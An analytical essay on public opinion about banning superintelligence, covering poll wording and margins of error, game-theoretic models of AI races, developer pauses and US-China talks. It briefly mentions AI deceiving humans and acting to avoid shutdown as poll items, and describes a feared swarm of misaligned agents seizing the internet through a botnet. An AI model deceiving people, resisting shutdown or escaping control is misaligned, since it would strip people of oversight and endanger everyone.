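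Americans also worry about losing control by delegating too much. In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. So the public takes a gradual loss of control at least as seriously as a sudden one, although a ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent the gradual kind.

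The results on competition with China are the most confusing, but they are consistent if people want to win but care more about safety. Most people in the CBS poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. The AI Policy Institute found the same ranking in 2023, when Vox reported that 67% of voters wanted to limit how powerful models could become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. The institute worded the argument about falling behind China in five ways, and a majority rejected it each time.

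| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov (Vox) | Early September 2023; 1,118 Americans | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute (Bryson Gillette) | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 30% never; 34% not until safe; 16% go ahead |
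| Data for Progress (Common Dreams) | Published 9 September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Support a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support; 25% oppose |
| Politico and Public First (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| CBS and YouGov (CBS News) | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
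| Reuters and Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good; 13% bad |
| Bryson Gillette (Mousicos) | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times) | Published October 2026; US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
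| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad; 42% good |

### How the question shapes the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters' support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The institute concludes that voters decline "the unregulated option". It described the standards in some detail, which may have made them more attractive.

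When pollsters don't ask people to choose between policies, people often support several that conflict. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both, although developers can't strictly do both at once. These people may have wanted something stricter than the current arrangement and said yes to any policy that sounded like it.

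Answers also depend on how a poll defines the AI. Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. It also asked about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. Only 17% of adults said nobody should ever build expert-level AI, though another 40% wanted proof of safety first.

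The bill's threshold is nearer to the lower of these two definitions. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A voter who wants to ban AI that outthinks everyone may not want to ban AI that only matches good professionals. Bryson Gillette's figures suggest that support for a permanent ban drops from 30% for the first to 17% for the second.

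Background information can also sway people's answers. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. It did not add that other researchers doubt this. It treated benefits and risks more evenly, describing both as very large and asking people to rate several of each. 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

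A sponsor can stretch a result further when announcing it. The Future of Life Institute's press release quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll had found that 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The 95% is everyone else, including about 11% of adults who were happy for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business, and those with no clear view.

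Polls by news organisations, which don't campaign for a ban, also show most Americans favouring caution, so the institute didn't invent it. But Reuters, CBS and the Associated Press mostly asked about AI in general. The questions about superintelligence came largely from groups that want tighter limits on AI. A neutral pollster could help by offering "never", "not until safe" and "go ahead" as answers to one question, using a definition of superintelligence that both sides had approved.

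A poll question about extinction can produce very different headlines depending on which answers are counted together. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Without the people who called the risk moderate, the total is 37%, not far from the 33% who told ABC and the Washington Post that the risk was high.

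#### What people know

Few respondents have thought much about superintelligence, and many know little about today's AI. Bryson Gillette gave people a list of 16 abilities and asked which ones AI already has. Among those who got at least 12 right, 72% wanted superhuman AI to be built only once it was safe, or never, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right.

It is hard to tell from this test whether people become more cautious as they learn more, because the score partly measures how alarming they already found AI. Two of the items were whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and Bryson Gillette counted "yes" as the correct answer to both. Someone who already found AI alarming would be likely to get these right.

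People who *say* they know a lot lean the other way. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 52% of people working in AI. They may understand the technology better than a 16-item test can show, or they may be protecting their jobs. Many of them also supported heavy regulation, which is another sign of how readily people agree to proposals when asked about each one separately.

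Timing may have affected the September 2026 polls, and some of the alarm could fade. Pollsters conducted them just after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risk of extinction, and 69% of people in the Reuters poll said they had followed AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Still, 63% already wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence in 2023, long before the break-ins. Americans' general attitudes to AI have since warmed for two years and then cooled in 2026, and the change was especially clear among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

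#### A margin of error, worked through

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which covers only the luck of who ends up in the sample. For Bryson Gillette's finding that 58% of 1,000 voters opposed building superintelligent AI, the standard formula gives

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: if the firm repeated the poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true figure. Here the range runs from 55% to 61%, so bad luck in the draw is unlikely to have created the majority.

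The formula assumes that every voter was equally likely to be in the sample. Real samples contain too many of some groups and too few of others, and pollsters correct for this by giving some answers more weight, which makes the result less precise. For the 1,007 people the AI Policy Institute interviewed in June, the simple formula gives a margin of at most 3.1 points, but the institute published a margin of 4.2 points, about what a purely random sample of 540 people would give.

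Even a margin of error of 4.2 points is small compared with the 42-point difference between the institute's two results for a ban. Margins of error don't account for the alternatives offered, the definition used or the order of the questions, and in polls about superintelligence these matter far more than random sampling error.

### A check from academic research

An academic survey offers a partial check on the sponsors' polls. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 US adults, collected between May and July 2023. The respondents came from commercial online panels and matched the census by age, sex, race, education, income and region.

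People rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so 4 is neutral. The average was 4.66 for banning the development of artificial general intelligence "that is smarter than humans", and 4.64 for a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Government regulation to slow AI down averaged only slightly higher, at 4.90. In the CBS poll, by contrast, people wanted to slow AI but not to stop it. The results probably differ because people in this survey were asked about smarter-than-human AI and could support both policies.

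The survey can also be used to estimate how much people tended to agree with whatever they read. Another statement *opposed* regulation to slow AI down, and its ratings averaged 3.40. Someone who gives the pro-regulation statement a 6 should give its opposite a 2, so the two averages should add up to 8. They add up to 8.30, which suggests that people leaned towards agreement by about 0.15 on each statement. The statements about bans had no opposites, but if people leaned the same way on those, the 4.66 would fall to about 4.5, which is still above neutral by more than the sampling error of about 0.12.

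This result leans the same way as the sponsors' polls, but the support looks mild. The average of 4.66 is about a fifth of the way from neutral to strong agreement, and respondents' answers varied widely.

Perceived risk from AI predicted support for bans much better than age, sex, income or politics did. Yet the average respondent did not agree that AI was likely to cause human extinction, rating that statement 3.86, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations. Many people who favour a ban may therefore be thinking of harms well short of the extinction that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Bullock and colleagues can't show that seeing AI as risky causes support for a ban, because people who want a ban for other reasons might also describe AI as riskier.

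### What it weighs in an election

In March 2026, Americans ranked AI 30th out of 40 issues in importance, although it was rising faster than any other, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* also found that few people named AI as a top priority. Someone who opposes superintelligence but cares more about rent might still vote for a candidate who promises lower rents and faster AI development.

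Opponents of superintelligence would also have struggled to find a party that shared their view. In the October poll for ABC and the Washington Post, 26% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. About half of Republicans and half of Democrats told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle it. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a poor test of what Americans think about superintelligence, because a candidate's victory reflects voters' views on dozens of subjects and the parties had not offered a clear choice on this one.

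The ballot measures in November concerned data centres rather than superintelligence. In the United States, 66% of adults told ABC and the Washington Post that they opposed building new data centres in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Noise, water and electricity bills are enough to explain much of this opposition. About six in ten Americans want to limit the number of new data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The article quotes a Republican who values data centres' computing power for keeping the country competitive but worries about their electricity use.

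People who object to data centres don't always object to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that regular users of AI are less negative about the technology than other people, but no less negative about data centres. A vote against a data centre is therefore weak evidence of the voter's opinion of superintelligence. Neighbours who only want a quiet street could still delay superintelligence, perhaps more than people who tell pollsters they fear it, because developers need the computing power.

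### Using AI while asking for less of it

Economists often trust what people do over what they say, and call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". In 2025, 46% of American adults used AI tools at least once a week. On this view, those adults have shown that they want AI by spending time and money on it, whereas telling a pollster that it should slow down requires no sacrifice.

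The objection has some force because few poll questions ask people to give anything up. Someone who supports a pause might reconsider if it delayed a treatment for her father's illness. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette poll, 58% of adults said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI. Majorities still chose restrictions when questions mentioned the drawback of falling behind China, but that is easier to accept than a relative's illness.

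Using a product shows only that people want that product on the terms offered. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments and is frustrated by the lack of regulation. If she stopped using it, she would have more work in the evenings, and the companies would build the next model anyway. Millions of people can likewise rely on chatbots and still prefer that nobody develop them into something smarter than everyone.

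Many Americans seem to think AI is good for them but bad for society. In a poll for ABC and the Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 50% said it was good for them personally. At least 7% of adults must have believed both, and the true share is probably larger. People's use of AI is some evidence that it benefits them, but their answers about society cover effects on other people, which aren't included in the price any customer pays.

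Frequent users of AI tend to be less wary of it. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in most other groups. People may become less afraid of AI as they get used to it, or those who are less afraid may start using it sooner. If familiarity reduces fear, opposition could shrink as AI spreads, even if superintelligence became no safer.

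### What people might say after discussion

A deliberative forum is one way to get past first reactions. Organisers choose a cross-section of the public, give them balanced information, let them question experts and one another, and then ask for their views. Forums on AI have mostly considered narrower subjects than superintelligence. In October 2023, for example, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, including whether they should be allowed to remember past conversations.

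People give firm answers about concrete proposals. The Fulcrum's *Artificial intelligence regulation* reports that 77% of Americans would let the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems, and that 74% would create a federal agency for AI. Majorities of both parties supported each measure, some of which came from bills before Congress. These results fit the preference for standards over a ban, but they don't show what people would choose if standards weren't enough.

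A forum on superintelligence would need to ask that question. Its members could hear from Yudkowsky and from Narayanan and Kapoor, then decide what should happen if no test could show that a system was controllable. Their conclusion might be more or less cautious than the poll responses, but it would carry more weight than answers people give in a few seconds about something many of them have only just heard described.

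### Whose answer counts

Sanders has said that people throughout the world should determine the future of humanity. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a perfect American poll would represent the views of only a small fraction of those people.

Polls in other rich Western countries have found broadly similar views. Politico's September 2026 poll also covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. The share of adults who wanted to pause AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% wanted to continue, according to the Romanian outlet Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Majorities in several of these countries would accept falling behind others if that meant developing AI more safely. But these countries and the United States together contain only about 8% of the world's population.

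Attitudes to AI differ among Western countries. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more likely than Western Europeans to view AI negatively. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes European publics as wanting "rules, not bans".

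Elsewhere, people are often more hopeful about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI. These surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't show that people want superintelligence.

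Concern is also spreading. In June 2026, Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia, about their worries for the next five years. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, more than chose immigration or energy security, according to GZERO Media (2026). But neither this survey nor the one for Politico included China, which has about a sixth of the world's people and the companies most likely to continue developing AI if American ones stopped.

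A 2023 Vox article about who should decide quotes Clark of Anthropic wondering how much permission developers need "before irrevocably changing society". A superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten everyone, wherever its makers lived. The inventors of the printing press and the telegraph did not ask permission, but a printing press could not escape its owner and harm people in other countries. The article compares building superintelligence to sending messages to aliens, about which the anthropologist Kathryn Denning asked why her own view should count for more than a six-year-old Namibian girl's, when both have the same amount at stake.

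On that view, Americans could not consent to the risk on the girl's behalf, even if 90% of them wanted superintelligence. But they could not refuse the benefits for her either. If a superintelligence could cure malaria, she might have more to gain from it than a healthy adult in Vermont. Supporters of a ban can reply that people can lift a ban later but may never be able to regain control. That is a good reason for caution, but people could die during a ban of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. The answer also depends on how large the risk is, and informed people's estimates range from close to zero to near certainty.

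The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would allow development only with strong public buy-in, but it doesn't specify how much support is strong or which public has to give it. In 2025, 16% of American adults were willing to let companies go ahead, which isn't strong support by any reasonable standard. An Indonesian majority in favour of AI would make up the difference only if Indonesians had also been asked about superintelligence and supported it.

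## Why competition can defeat a shared wish not to build

Even if people in every country considered superintelligence and turned it down, it might still be built. Governments do have ways to intervene, because engineers need chips, electricity and money to build it, and governments can tax, license or forbid their use. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders said in the interview that the Los Angeles Times carried. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

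A society's decision not to build superintelligence binds only that society. If the United States stops and China continues, superintelligence still arrives, but with a different owner. The same is true of two rival companies in California. Each rival may prefer a world where nobody builds superintelligence to one where everybody does, yet still build it for fear that the others will.

### A game between two states

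Suppose two states must each choose whether to build superintelligence or stop, with the following invented payoffs. If both stop, each gets 10. If one builds alone and keeps control, it gets 30, and its rival, which it can dominate, gets −20. If both build and keep control, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. If either loses control, both get −100. The probability of losing control is *p* if one state builds and *q* if both do, where *q* is higher because there are two systems that could go wrong and both states are in a hurry.

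A state that builds alone can expect

30(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 30 − 130*p*.

A state that stops while its rival builds can expect

−20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −20 − 80*p*.

If both build, each can expect −100*q*.

| *p* | *q* | Build alone | Stop while the rival builds | Both build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 30 − 13 = 17 | −20 − 8 = −28 | −15 | Build, whatever the rival does |
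| 0.2 | 0.3 | 30 − 26 = 4 | −20 − 16 = −36 | −30 | Stop only if the rival stops |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 30 − 39 = −9 | −20 − 24 = −44 | −50 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

With the lowest risks, a state gets 17 by building and 10 by stopping if its rival stops. If its rival builds, the state gets −15 by building and −28 by stopping. Building is better in both cases, so both states build and each expects −15, although each would have got 10 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A referendum in either country would not solve it, because voters who wanted the best for their country would face the same payoffs.

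When *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.3, each state wants to do what the other does. If the rival stops, stopping brings 10 and building brings 4. If the rival builds, stopping brings −36 and building brings −30. If a state thinks its rival will stop with probability *r*, stopping is worth 10*r* − 36(1 − *r*) and building is worth 4*r* − 30(1 − *r*), so stopping is better when *r* is more than one half. Promises, inspections and a history of keeping agreements could therefore decide the outcome, though they would not change the best choice at the lower risks.

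At the highest risk levels, a state should stop even if its rival goes ahead. Joining in would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 50%, and that added risk is worse for the state than being dominated by its rival.

A state should stay out of a race that its rival has started only if *q* is greater than 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Its decision therefore depends on how much danger its own project would add. If a government thought its rival was likely to lose control, but that a second project would make no difference to the danger, *q* would equal *p*. It would then always do better to join, however frightened it was, so fear of a rival's recklessness can keep a race going as well as confidence can.

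The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one believes the highest figures and the other the lowest, the first will stop and the second will build. The cautious government then expects −44 and can't do better by changing only its own decision. So whether a society can choose to live without superintelligence depends partly on how dangerous its rivals think the system is, and evidence that convinces only one government may not help much.

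Real states can slow down a little, watch what their rivals do and respond, which makes cooperation easier than in a game where each side chooses once without knowing the other's choice. But this only works while the race continues, because a state that builds superintelligence first may have nothing to fear from retaliation.

### How careful are the racers?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which no team can opt out. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

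A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

If teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If they all know one another's skill, the best team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. It doesn't choose a higher level because the second team would then find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it.

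With µ = 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. If teams know nobody's skill, not even their own, halving enmity (*e*) cuts the risk with five teams from 60% to 20%.

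Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their relative positions. In this example, two teams without this knowledge can both maintain complete safety. Once they can see that they are close, the leader gives up some safety to stay ahead.

Two of the model's simplifications are especially important. It assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, whereas in 2026 the leading developers overtake one another every few months. It also assumes that teams can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements and joint projects as ways out of the race, and they note that secrecy, which appears to reduce risk in the model, makes such agreements harder to reach.

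### Developers ask for a slower race

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the coming of very powerful AI a passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he wanted the industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

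The essay's title echoes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei linked to when he stated his goal. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time over each model to make it safe, without halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about misaligned agents from the weak models of the time, just as they would learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

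His plan had three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's main rivals, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for the proposal. Trump rejected it, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

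Karpf raised a different objection, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A speed limit that applies to everyone tends to keep the leader in front, so competitors have reason to suspect a leader who proposes one, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. In the two-state game, a leader who sincerely wants everyone to stop would say the same thing as one who wants to protect its lead, so rivals would have to guess which they faced.

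### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company says it did so at a "real competitive cost", but gives no date for the restart. OpenAI had presumably resumed testing its best models by 17 November, when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

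Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. No incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and Amodei says the company will extend it if its safety work isn't good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to make future models more capable.

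These measures may delay dangerous capabilities very little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate their effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He finds that Anthropic's six-week delay of one large training run, during which the rest of its research continued, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

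The mathematician Olle Häggström is less impressed by the wait. In September he compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revises the slower speed to 85. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

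Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a pause has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, and a false statement would have carried legal risk. But Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so the delay did not stop Anthropic from selling new models that autumn.

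Two of the leading companies paused on their own, which is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no competitor ever slows down alone. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company could stop for long without falling too far behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models until 18 November. If he and Lifland are both right, Anthropic gave up a meaningful part of its lead to delay dangerous AI by a few days. That is a bad trade for any company acting alone, and a strong reason to want rules that bind its competitors too.

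### An agreement or a law

On 30 November, within hours of each other, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published different proposals for binding everyone. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. They also complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. OpenAI is therefore in the position of a state in the middle row of the table, which would stop if it were confident enough that its rival would.

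Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) summarises an essay that proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax these limits as safety improves. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The essay argues that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind less careful ones.

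OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, but that Pachocki has admitted perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

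Armstrong and colleagues' result about what rivals know of each other's capabilities gives reason to worry that if developers publish precise measures of capability before agreeing to slow down, a company that sees a rival close behind may cut its safety work. Once they have an agreement, the same measures help each developer check whether the others are keeping it. Publishing before agreeing is therefore riskier, although it may be the only way to build enough trust for an agreement.

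*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block dangerous models. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that if this wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months.

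The game shows how a law can stop companies from building when good intentions can't. Suppose two companies face the payoffs in the first row, where building is always best, and a government fines any company that builds. A fine of more than 7 makes stopping better when the rival stops, because building alone is worth 17 and stopping together is worth 10. A fine of more than 13 makes stopping better even when the rival builds, because −15 minus the fine is then below −28. Both companies then stop and get 10 instead of −15, so both should welcome the law.

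Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that such rules would let the biggest companies keep out smaller ones, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. A government that can halt a company's training could use that power against its political opponents as easily as against a dangerous model. Amodei partly addresses these concerns by asking for a well-defined administrative process, but Congress has not yet written one.

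Amodei also hopes to give companies an incentive to be cautious without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives companies a reason to copy practices that employees like, such as publishing safety research, but much less reason to give up a product worth billions. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, and that its progress draws competitors along too.

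Zvi also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first is about competition. Someone who holds the other two strongly enough doesn't share the wish not to build, and would build even if every rival agreed to stop.

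### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A national law can make American companies stop building superintelligence, but no government can fine China for building it. Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step towards an agreement in September 2026, when their governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The two governments did not even use the same name for the dialogue, which the White House announced as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

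Before Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

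None of this slows AI development in either country. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline to avoid an accidental war. They banned most nuclear tests that summer but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. An incident channel is useful in the same way. It also lets each side learn how dangerous the other believes AI to be, and the best choice in the game depends on that belief.

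Without an agreement, the United States could still slow down alone, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that it would give up less by doing so than people assume. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, counting from public release, and the article puts the full gap at about nine months because American companies keep their best models in-house for a while. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese companies make up much of the difference by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models (called distillation), and they buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old.

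If American companies delayed releasing new models by an extra six months, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from and might fall about six months further behind. But the delay wouldn't slow the American companies' internal work. Limits on computing power or automated research would, and the author expects such limits to use up part of the American lead, though probably not all of it.

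The lead also limits how much time a country can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and halves its pace, while China continues as before. China catches up after 18 months, in which the United States has made nine months' worth of progress and so gained nine months for safety work. If the United States had stopped completely, China would have caught up after nine months, and the gain would have been the same. The gain is nine months however much the United States slows, unless China slows too, which it might do somewhat if it had less to copy.

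A nine-month lead is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. He wants to lengthen it by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and by protecting American models from theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls may also add to the hostility that makes races dangerous, and the Global Times' reaction suggests they already do.

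Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research now, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. This strategy suits the middle row of the game, where stopping first may persuade a doubtful rival that stopping is safe. If Beijing holds the lowest estimate of the risk, an American pause will only improve its chances of building superintelligence alone.

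### Is it bound to happen eventually?

Some people think that all of this only postpones superintelligence. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. On this view, if one laboratory or country abandons a technology, another will take it up sooner or later. Several peoples invented farming and writing independently, which gives the conjecture some support.

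The conjecture would hold whether superintelligence was built in 2028 or 2128, but the later date would give people another century to learn how to control it. Bostrom concludes that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. That order matters to the 34% of Americans who told Bryson Gillette that they would wait until superintelligence was safe. Their preference is compatible with the conjecture, unlike the preference that superintelligence never be built.

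Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people concerned about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. She pointed out that societies often hold back technologies that somebody would profit from, such as human cloning, nuclear power and some medical research. This usually happens through researchers choosing other subjects, regulators asking for evidence and investors losing interest, without anyone having to impose a worldwide dictatorship.

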